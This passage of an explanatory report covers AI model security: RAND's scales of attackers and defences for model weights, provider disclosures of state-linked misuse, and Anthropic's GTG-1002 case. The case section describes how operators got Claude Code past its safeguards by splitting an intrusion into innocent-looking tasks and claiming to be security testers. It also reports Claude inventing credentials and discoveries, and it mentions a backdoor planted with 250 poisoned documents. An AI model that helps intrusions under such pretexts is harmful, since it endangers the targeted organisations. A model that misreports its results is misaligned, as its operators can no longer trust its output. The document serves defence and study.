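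Better information sharing would reduce the part of the problem that comes from victims not reporting incidents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The respondents ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. A laboratory could use such systems to warn others about a false applicant or a quiet intrusion without a public announcement, though they cannot help with thefts that no victim has noticed.

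## 2024: RAND's ranking of attackers and defences

A company has to protect its models before the record of past thefts is complete, so it can base its defences on what an attacker with a given number of people, budget and amount of time could do. Sella Nevo and five colleagues took this approach in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They ranked attackers by five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) and defences by five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, should be able to stop most attacks up to OC3.

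The report covers only the theft or copying of model weights. RAND chose weights because they contain the results of nearly all the money and work that go into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while anyone who had the weights could produce a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) for an estimated half a cent or less. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. An engineer can memorise a model's design, but a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and may show up in network traffic.

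### How the researchers built the scales

Nevo's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The team also looked for past attacks in academic papers, official documents, security firms' reports and the press.

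The researchers included a method of attack in the catalogue if they found evidence that somebody had used it against a real system. Without such evidence, they included only some new attacks on AI that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced state methods that several experts said were in use but secret. To judge how feasible each method was for each level of attacker, they showed the experts draft estimates and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The researchers disregarded an expert's view only when the evidence contradicted it, for instance if the expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

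### Five levels of attacker

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
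| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, and infrastructure built over decades |

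The levels rank operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence service can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations that matter most to them. A company deciding whether to prepare for OC5 must therefore judge whether its models would be among a state's few highest priorities.

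RAND does not place past operations on the scale, but examples in its appendix suggest roughly where they would fall. Holding nearly 23,000 databases to ransom took little more than OC1 resources, because their owners had left them online without a password. The hacker who got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving an employee fits OC2. The creators of the SamSam ransomware, who had made about $5.9 million by 2018 from victims with out-of-date software, look like OC3, as does an insider such as Linwei Ding. A group based in China fits OC4, having used a log-in stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of US government security-clearance records. Stuxnet is probably the best-known public example of OC5. Its operators reportedly set up front companies and attacked five suppliers to get the malware into the Iranian plant.

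Lapsus$ is harder to place. This loose group, which included teenagers, broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with methods such as tricking employees and hijacking phone numbers. Its resources were closer to OC2 than to OC4, yet its victims were companies that many intelligence services would want to breach. The damage an attack does is therefore weak evidence of the attacker's level.

### The catalogue of attacks

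The catalogue contains 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated data or networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which means recruiting, coercing or planting people

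Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, guards at the data centre do not protect a copy of the weights that a researcher has forgotten on a poorly protected server.

Every vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. "Success" means progress towards the weights, possibly with several obstacles remaining, and RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with only basic security. A 5 therefore does not mean that the attacker would probably steal a well-guarded model. The following scores are a selection.

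| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery or persuasion of staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion of staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
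| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of a site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These estimates give states little advantage over criminals in deceiving employees, because criminals are already good at it. States have a larger advantage in methods that need patience or an existing stockpile, such as using zero-days. RAND points out that a defender with a few layers of protection may survive an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can defeat many of the usual precautions.

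Nine vectors in the full table score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more than 1 for at least one level of state operation. They include planted candidates, pressure through investors, armed break-ins and spying on the signals that equipment gives off. A company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against any of them. The report's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another, which is a small discrepancy but a good reason not to treat the scores as precise.

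### From attackers to defences

RAND largely used these scores to assign each defensive measure to a security level. It put a measure at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the attack the measure defends against, then adjusted the lists with the experts over several rounds. For example, planted candidates score 1 at OC3 and 3 at OC4, so measures aimed specifically at them should first appear at SL4.

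The cut-off has a weakness, because a score of 1 can still mean a chance of success of nearly one in five. If each of five independent attempts had a 15 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its rule doesn't account for how many there are likely to be. Anthropic has disclosed that people applied for jobs under false identities, which suggests that at least this kind of attempt is not rare.

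SL1 and SL2 are mostly good general practice. A company at these levels updates its software promptly, requires more than a password to log in, keeps encrypted weights on servers and never on laptops, and hires outside specialists to test its defences. These levels are not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

SL3 assumes the attacker may already be inside. The company keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff can use them only in ways that make copying difficult. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company also maintains two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

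A model's size helps the defender when each person can take out only a limited amount of data. One of RAND's suggested limits is 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and 50 people would need 20 months. But a compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well as the whole, so RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. At a tenth of the size, 50 people would need two months.

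At SL4 the company stops relying on software for its most important protections, since a state may have a stock of flaws in it that its developers don't know about. It keeps the weights in physically separate installations, where hardware limits how much data can leave, for example to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Every connection to the outside goes through special-purpose chips that cannot run other programs. The company also adopts confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, although this was not ready for commercial use on AI chips in 2024. The security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten with first-hand experience of state-level attackers, and can now overrule product managers. The company also increases the number of independent layers to four.

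SL5 requires the weights to be completely isolated, either on a network with no general outside connection or inside a tamper-proof device that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. The company must also write its own software or get it from exceptionally trustworthy sources, maintain eight independent layers of security, and leave a broken service down if repairing it would mean breaking a security rule. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time and that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

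### A bribed employee at OC3, OC4 and OC5

RAND's scores for bribery and extortion barely change between OC3 and OC5, so it estimates that a powerful state is only slightly more likely than a criminal gang to recruit an employee by these means. The two still require very different defences, because the state can do much more with a recruited employee.

A gang at OC3 might offer an engineer money or threaten violence. Under SL3, the company screens people with access every six months, trains staff to recognise and report an approach, and tells them it monitors their use of the weights. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In most cases they had not, so under SL3 an engineer working alone should also be unable to copy the weights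 or rewrite the code that protects them.

A recruiter for an intelligence service at OC4 might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, and the employee may never learn that a foreign state is involved. The service can also use log-ins stolen from other staff alongside its recruit's, which would defeat a rule that two people must approve a change. RAND's SL4 therefore requires a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that controls the weights, so that an attacker cannot propose and approve one overnight. Two employees together still need further approval to enter the installation. The company also puts people with direct access through a reliability programme like the one for US personnel who handle nuclear weapons, tells staff how to report a senior manager to the FBI, and vets its investors in case a state applies pressure through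 them.

An OC5 operation may spend years placing people in a company or threaten an employee's family. At SL5, senior managers and staff who handle sensitive material have bodyguards and support from counterintelligence specialists, and nobody works with the system alone. The company also gives up emergency access, so it cannot recover the data if it loses a key. The tamper-proof device would be the strongest protection against coercion, because employees have no way to extract what it protects. From SL3 to SL5, the safety of the weights depends less and less on any one person being honest or resisting threats.

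### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

A defender can use the scale without knowing who will attack. Proofpoint could not say whether the people who emailed SugarGh0st to staff at an AI organisation worked for a state, but a company that receives such emails can still choose the level of attack it wants to withstand and compare its defences with the list. The scale also helps outsiders question a company. Several developers had already promised security in proportion to the dangers of their models, but without concrete plans for how to provide it. RAND does not say which level any company needs, and it says its lists are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

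The estimates rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about states. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some said that weights could not be safe unless a company cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND reports these disputes and reasonably offers the lists as a starting point for companies to adapt, but the disagreement makes the SL4 and SL5 lists much less certain guides to what will work than the SL2 list.

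Further interviews might not settle the matter, because most of the relevant evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, which is partly why RAND relied on testimony. RAND also warns that the price of an attack can mislead, because a state that already owns the tools and infrastructure pays only to use them again. These are good arguments for treating the estimates as cautious, but outsiders cannot check the testimony. RAND also assumes in most of its analysis that a foreign state is stealing in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government used its powers against domestic firms.

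The ranking uses people and money as a measure of skill, which made more sense before AI systems could supply some of the skill. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that groups associated with states were using AI tools in cyber operations. If such tools let one person do the work of ten, the resources listed for OC2 would be enough for an OC3 attack. The definitions would still apply, because they compare an operation with what ten professionals could do, whether or not ten take part. But there would be many more attackers at OC3, and a company that had settled for SL2 because it expected few of them would have to reconsider. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including the deception of employees and all five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, although the score for that skill rises from 2 at OC2 to 4 at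 OC3.

RAND's focus on weights leaves out most of what people are known to have stolen. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and the hacker who entered OpenAI's forum in 2023 took details from staff discussions. RAND partly covers distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. The catalogue includes it, and SL3 requires a company to look for suspicious patterns of queries across many accounts and block them. But the experts gave distillation low scores, and most agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. The measures that isolate the weights, which make up much of SL4 and SL5, don't stop a customer from buying answers and training another model on them. Such a customer also fits the ranking badly, because distillation may require money and accounts more than skill at breaking in.

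An attacker may also want to alter a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, credit RAND with a framework for keeping weights secret but find no equivalent for protecting models against tampering. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 malicious documents in the training data. An attacker without access to the weights could try this by publishing text that a developer later collects. RAND had excluded tampering from its scope and called for separate work on it.

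### Extensions since 2024

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and extend the appendix on attacks. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) made the largest extension of the method in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applying it to the techniques and know-how that make models better. They estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a thief could save years of work. They kept the five levels of attacker, listed 44 attack vectors and added five "insight security levels" to the existing levels for weights. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

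Know-how is harder to protect, since it sits in documents, messages and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing up information so that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every attacker from OC1 upwards. In 2024, bribery had scored 1 at both OC1 and OC2. The change does not show that amateurs have become better at bribery, because the two ratings concern different assets and the newer one also covers accidental leaks by employees.

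Other work has focused on SL5, the top of RAND's scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, takes its name and its definition of the attacker from RAND and sets requirements for AI data centres. It aims to keep developers productive and to update the rules as needed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that its authors say engineers could build today with proven technology. The design covers only the running of finished models and depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so it does not overturn the finding that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. The authors recommend it for national security, emergency response and trial projects rather than general use.

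None of these documents obliges a company to do anything. RAND separately studied how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties for violations.

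## 2024 and 2025: AI providers begin to report state-linked users

RAND's researchers depended on interviews because states keep most of their operations secret. In the same year, AI companies began to publish evidence from the requests that state-linked groups sent to their models, a source that earlier investigators never had. The company that runs a commercial model can read these requests, so it may learn what an attacker is planning before any victim notices an intrusion.

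### The disclosure of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor, announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to four states. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the companies found the accounts. Microsoft already tracked more than 300 attackers, including 160 state groups. Its analysts collected activity from infrastructure they associated with those groups and passed it to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its own service. The companies therefore had suspects before they read any requests. The table combines Microsoft's account with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published the same day.

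| Group | State link, as Microsoft described it | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165 | Satellite communication protocols, radar imaging, basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korean, with no agency named | Experts and institutions concerned with North Korea, publicly known software flaws, text for deceptive emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Assessed as connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Deceptive emails, code for apps and websites, ways for malware to avoid detection |
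| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese, "state-affiliated" | Companies and security tools, scripts, debugging, translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese, "state-affiliated" | Intelligence agencies and prominent people, coding errors, translation of technical papers |

Only the first entry clearly describes a state-run actor. "State-affiliated" could mean an intelligence unit or a contractor, and neither company said which.

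The requests were useful evidence of what the groups intended. Microsoft thought that Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar might relate to the war in Ukraine. Emerald Sleet had spent 2023 impersonating universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to answer its emails, so the experts it searched for were likely victims. One email that Crimson Sandstorm drafted was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built.

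OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. Its earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside experts had produced the same result. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models and no particularly novel techniques. Salmon Typhoon seemed to use the service much like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for help with apparently malicious code.

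The finding covered what the groups requested, and neither company could say how much the answers had helped in later operations. The method of discovery also limited who they could find, because the leads would not have included a group that opened accounts from servers Microsoft had never seen. The disclosure is good evidence that five known groups had tried the technology, but it does not show how many others had.

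### How the findings changed

OpenAI kept publishing cases, many of them about propaganda at first. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published in October, also covered state-linked hackers. In February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two operations that appeared to come from China. One, which OpenAI named Peer Review, was connected with an apparent surveillance project. The other, Sponsored Discontent, produced anti-American articles in Spanish.

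Google's threat intelligence group reported in January 2025 that government-backed users of its Gemini models were working faster but had not developed new capabilities. In November it described malware that sent requests to a language model while running on a victim's machine. Forest Blizzard, one of the five groups reported in 2024, had used such malware in Ukraine.

Anthropic saw the largest change in how attackers used AI. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that in March 2025 attackers were still copying text from a chatbot to build malware and deceptive emails. After Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming tool that can also run commands, attackers used it to produce scripts more quickly. In June the company found an attacker using Claude during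 break-ins, which it called "vibe hacking", though people still directed the work. Three months later it found a group that had Claude carry out most of an operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls this "a fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI.

OpenAI was more cautious, and in October 2025 it still judged that attackers were adding AI to old methods to save time and that its models gave them no new offensive capability. The two companies disagreed less than their language suggests, since the attackers Anthropic described also used familiar methods, though people had to do less of the work. The companies' products may explain part of the difference, because a coding agent connected to other software can carry out tasks that a chatbot can only describe.

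Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they prefer striking ones, so their reports are better evidence of the most advanced misuse they have noticed than of what a typical state-linked user does.

### How a provider investigates

An investigation often starts with an automatic alarm. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise harmful activity, and YARA rules, which search for patterns that analysts specify. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, explained the process to Congress in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), one of these systems prompted a human investigation of the September campaign. A single alarm proves little, because a company testing its own defences may make the same request as an intruder. One congressman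 suggested instantly flagging anyone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities, but that would flag a lot of ordinary security work.

Investigators then look for other accounts controlled by the same people. They can compare payment details, phone numbers, network addresses, times of use and the wording of requests. None of these is conclusive. Attackers can pay with stolen cards, and those in the September campaign ran many accounts through a private network that hid where the requests came from. Requests generated by the same attack software may be harder to disguise, since the operators would have to alter the software for each account. Much of this sorting is too much for people to do alone. OpenAI uses its own models to pursue leads, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse data from the September campaign.

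Analysts then compare the accounts with what others have reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a later example. Its analysts found that a cluster with a Russian-speaking operator was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had separately described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Such a match is valuable because the two companies had different information about the operation.

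Anthropic gives each cluster a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group. The September cluster became GTG-1002.

Banning the accounts early protects victims, but it also warns the operators and stops the provider from gathering more evidence. Over ten days, Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them, while still working out the extent of the campaign.

The provider must also decide whom to tell, since it may be the only organisation that knows about an attack the target's defences stopped. Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, and it shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers with which it had agreements. Such sharing depends partly on a US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire at the end of January 2026, and witnesses at the hearing urged Congress to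 renew it. Graham could not say how much the Department of Homeland Security or its cyber agency could see of incidents like this one.

Finally, the provider uses the case to improve its safeguards. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started developing methods for investigating operations spread over many accounts, since checking each request in isolation had failed to stop this operation.

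### What the logs contain and what they miss

A company that discovers an intruder usually sees only what happened on its own network, but an AI provider can see every target the attacker gave the model, including those where the intrusion failed. The provider can also read the attacker's instructions, cover story and corrections when something goes wrong, which are unusually direct evidence of intent.

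The logs are less useful for judging results. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and anything those teams did without Claude would not appear in Anthropic's records. A provider also cannot tell from the requests alone whether the stolen material mattered to the victim. Because the model's output may describe a success that never happened, investigators have to check it against outside evidence or the responses from the attacked systems.

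Each provider sees only its own service. The Chinese operations that OpenAI reported in February 2025 had also used or tried to use another US developer's models. The malware that Forest Blizzard used in Ukraine queried a Chinese open-weight model on a third company's servers, so Google learned of it by studying the malware rather than from Gemini's logs. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no provider records.

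### GTG-1002: the campaign

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The group had chosen roughly 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic announced the case on 13 November without naming the targets.

The operators had built an agent framework around Claude Code. It connected many instances of the model to ordinary, mostly open-source security programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools. The framework divided each operation into small tasks that looked legitimate by themselves. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to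 do it.

Once the framework was running, an operator entered a target and Claude examined its network for weaknesses. Claude reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead with a break-in. The model then wrote and used attack code, collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. A person approved using those passwords to go further into the network. Claude searched the stolen data and sorted it by intelligence value, but people made the final decision about what to take. The model kept notes throughout so another operator could take over or resume the work days later.

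Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It is unclear what the percentage measures. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and bases it on the pace and volume of requests, while Graham told Congress that it was the share of tasks Claude had automated. Measuring working time would give a different figure. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If the person spent two minutes when Claude worked for one hour, and ten minutes when it worked for four, the person supplied only 3 or 4 per cent of the time. But none of these figures appears to include the work of building the framework. Counting that work would raise the human share, perhaps by a lot.

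Graham estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, though he called the estimate preliminary. RAND also assumes a team of ten experienced professionals for an OC3 operation. If Graham's estimate is about right, a state service with the framework could run several such operations with the staff it once needed for one.

Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number at four. CyberScoop's article opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations, which mistakes the number of targets for the number of victims. In one successful case, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and identified its valuable databases. At a technology company, it searched internal systems for proprietary information.

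Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time automation saved. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham acknowledged that the group's methods were not new. Defenders already had ways to detect many of the tools.

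### The attribution to China

The full report called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group but gave no evidence. In the shorter announcement, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in this attribution. Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasons. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets suited the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks and stopped at weekends and on Chinese holidays. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

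The working hours are the weakest part of this evidence, since they are easy to fake and Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone. The holidays point more specifically to China, but two weeks of activity and a ten-day investigation would include only three or four weekends. Such evidence still has some value when attackers use AI, because people still had to start each operation and approve its main steps, and analysts can study when they did so.

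The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence. Graham said that the group controlled the network that hid its location. If only Chinese state operators had used that network before, the group's control of it would be hard to explain without state involvement, but the evidence would be weaker if a contractor rented the network to several customers. Anthropic has not published enough for an outsider to tell. Anthropic also could not rely on rare malware, one of the better clues in older cases, because the group mostly used programs that anybody can download.

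Anthropic's term "state-sponsored" also leaves the form of state involvement open, since it could mean an intelligence unit or a hired company. Graham's testimony named the Chinese Communist Party, rather than the state, as the sponsor. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

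Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have good reason to build its own system rather than use an American service that was likely to catch it. She suggested that the group might have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but the group had worked hard to hide its location and purpose. Chinese groups had also used OpenAI's service before, and Graham thought the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and working as an agent.

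### Objections and later evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the announcement. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and nothing defenders could act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This arrangement excluded other possible victims and independent analysts. Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several clusters.

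Others doubted that the model had done so much by itself. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an exaggerated figure in its announcement, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second.

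Later evidence has made the claim of autonomy much easier to believe. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe British and American tests on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to cross. By July 2026, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) also records a real case from the first half of that year in which an AI agent did its own reconnaissance and moved through a network. The argument that agents are incapable of such work is now weak, but neither source establishes what Claude did in September 2025 or resolves Easterly's questions about that campaign.

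The objection about commercial interest is harder to settle. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the researcher Daniel Card dismisses the report as "marketing guff". Saying that a model can do the work of ten hackers does advertise the model, and Anthropic used the announcement to recommend AI for defence. The company also wanted the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Graham argued for this in the same testimony, and a congressman cited the attack as a reason to stop a planned sale of Nvidia chips. But Anthropic also had to admit that its safeguards had failed and that its model invented results, which a company is unlikely to want to advertise. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but they do not show that its account is false.

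Little independent evidence about GTG-1002 has followed. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) accepted the Chinese attribution in its letter asking Anthropic to testify, but its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* uses more cautious wording, calling the group "likely China nexus". Its list of techniques relies on one source throughout, so it records Anthropic's findings in a standard form without confirming them. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise accept the case based on Anthropic's report and other people's analyses of it. The attribution in all three places therefore rests on one investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic itself referred to the operation as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". "Suspected" is a weaker claim than "high confidence", but Anthropic did not explain the wording,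 which may just be loose phrasing.

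## 2026: what larger sets of misuse cases show

GTG-1002 was a single operation, which Anthropic publicised because it was unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published other reports over the rest of the year, so readers can check how far the companies' observations agree.

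### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automatic safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 during the year, and the researchers chose those with enough detail on record to compare with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. They identified the techniques in a summary of each account's activity and matched each one to a catalogue entry. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The totals describe malicious users in general, without separating state-linked users from criminals.

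Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 574 of them develop tools for an attack, including 560 who were writing malware. About 65 per cent of all the users asked for ways to disguise files or code. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Over the year, their use of Claude shifted slightly towards work inside networks. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9 per cent more common and automated removal of data became 6.2 per cent more common, while tool-building fell by 12 per cent.

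### What the risk score measures

The researchers gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the impact, whether observed or only possible. Traditional formulas multiply factors of this kind:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

A single zero makes the whole result zero. That is right for a forecast, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. ARiES adds its parts instead:

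score = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

A user with plainly malicious aims who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim might score 0.8, 0.7 and 0 on an invented scale where each part runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which removes the account from the analyst's list, while adding them gives 1.5 out of 3, which keeps it there. But an inexperienced user who stumbles on a self-spreading exploit while experimenting, with no intention of using it, could also total 1.5. The chance of a successful attack is very different in the two cases, so the total can help analysts decide which accounts deserve attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

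By this measure, 33.5 per cent of the accounts were medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding riskier users, relative to low-risk ones, which would be a large improvement for one year. For example, if 200 low-risk and 250 riskier users were active in each half, and Anthropic caught all the low-risk users in both halves but only 100 of the riskier ones in the first and all 250 in the second, the riskier users' share of the bans would rise from 33 to 56 per cent without any change in behaviour. Some improvement in detection is likely, because the company strengthened it in the second half of the study, after GTG-1002.

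Claude also became more capable during the year, and a more capable model contributes more to the harm even if its users make the same requests. The number of people using AI for attacks may be growing, as the researchers also conclude, but a percentage of selected accounts cannot establish that.

### Skill, techniques and GTG-1002

Skill and range of techniques, the measures threat analysts have usually used to judge attackers, were weak predictors of the ARiES score. Skill is one component of the score, so the researchers compared it with the rest of the score and found a correlation of r = 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation between accounts. For the number of techniques, the correlation was r = 0.27, or about 7 per cent of the variation. Scores did not differ detectably between people who used Claude through a chat window, a programming interface or Claude Code.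 Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the agent framework that let Claude link the techniques into one operation and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for that behaviour, and Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE how to add one.

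This is a good argument against judging an attacker by counting techniques, but it is weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. Operations score higher when the model contributes more, so one that Claude largely carried out was bound to rank high. GTG-1002's operators also needed skill to build their framework. The study covers only users Anthropic banned, not those it missed or those who used other models. An account that ran a long operation probably left more to classify than one that asked a few questions, so the sample may over-represent active users.

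### GTG-20006: Russian espionage

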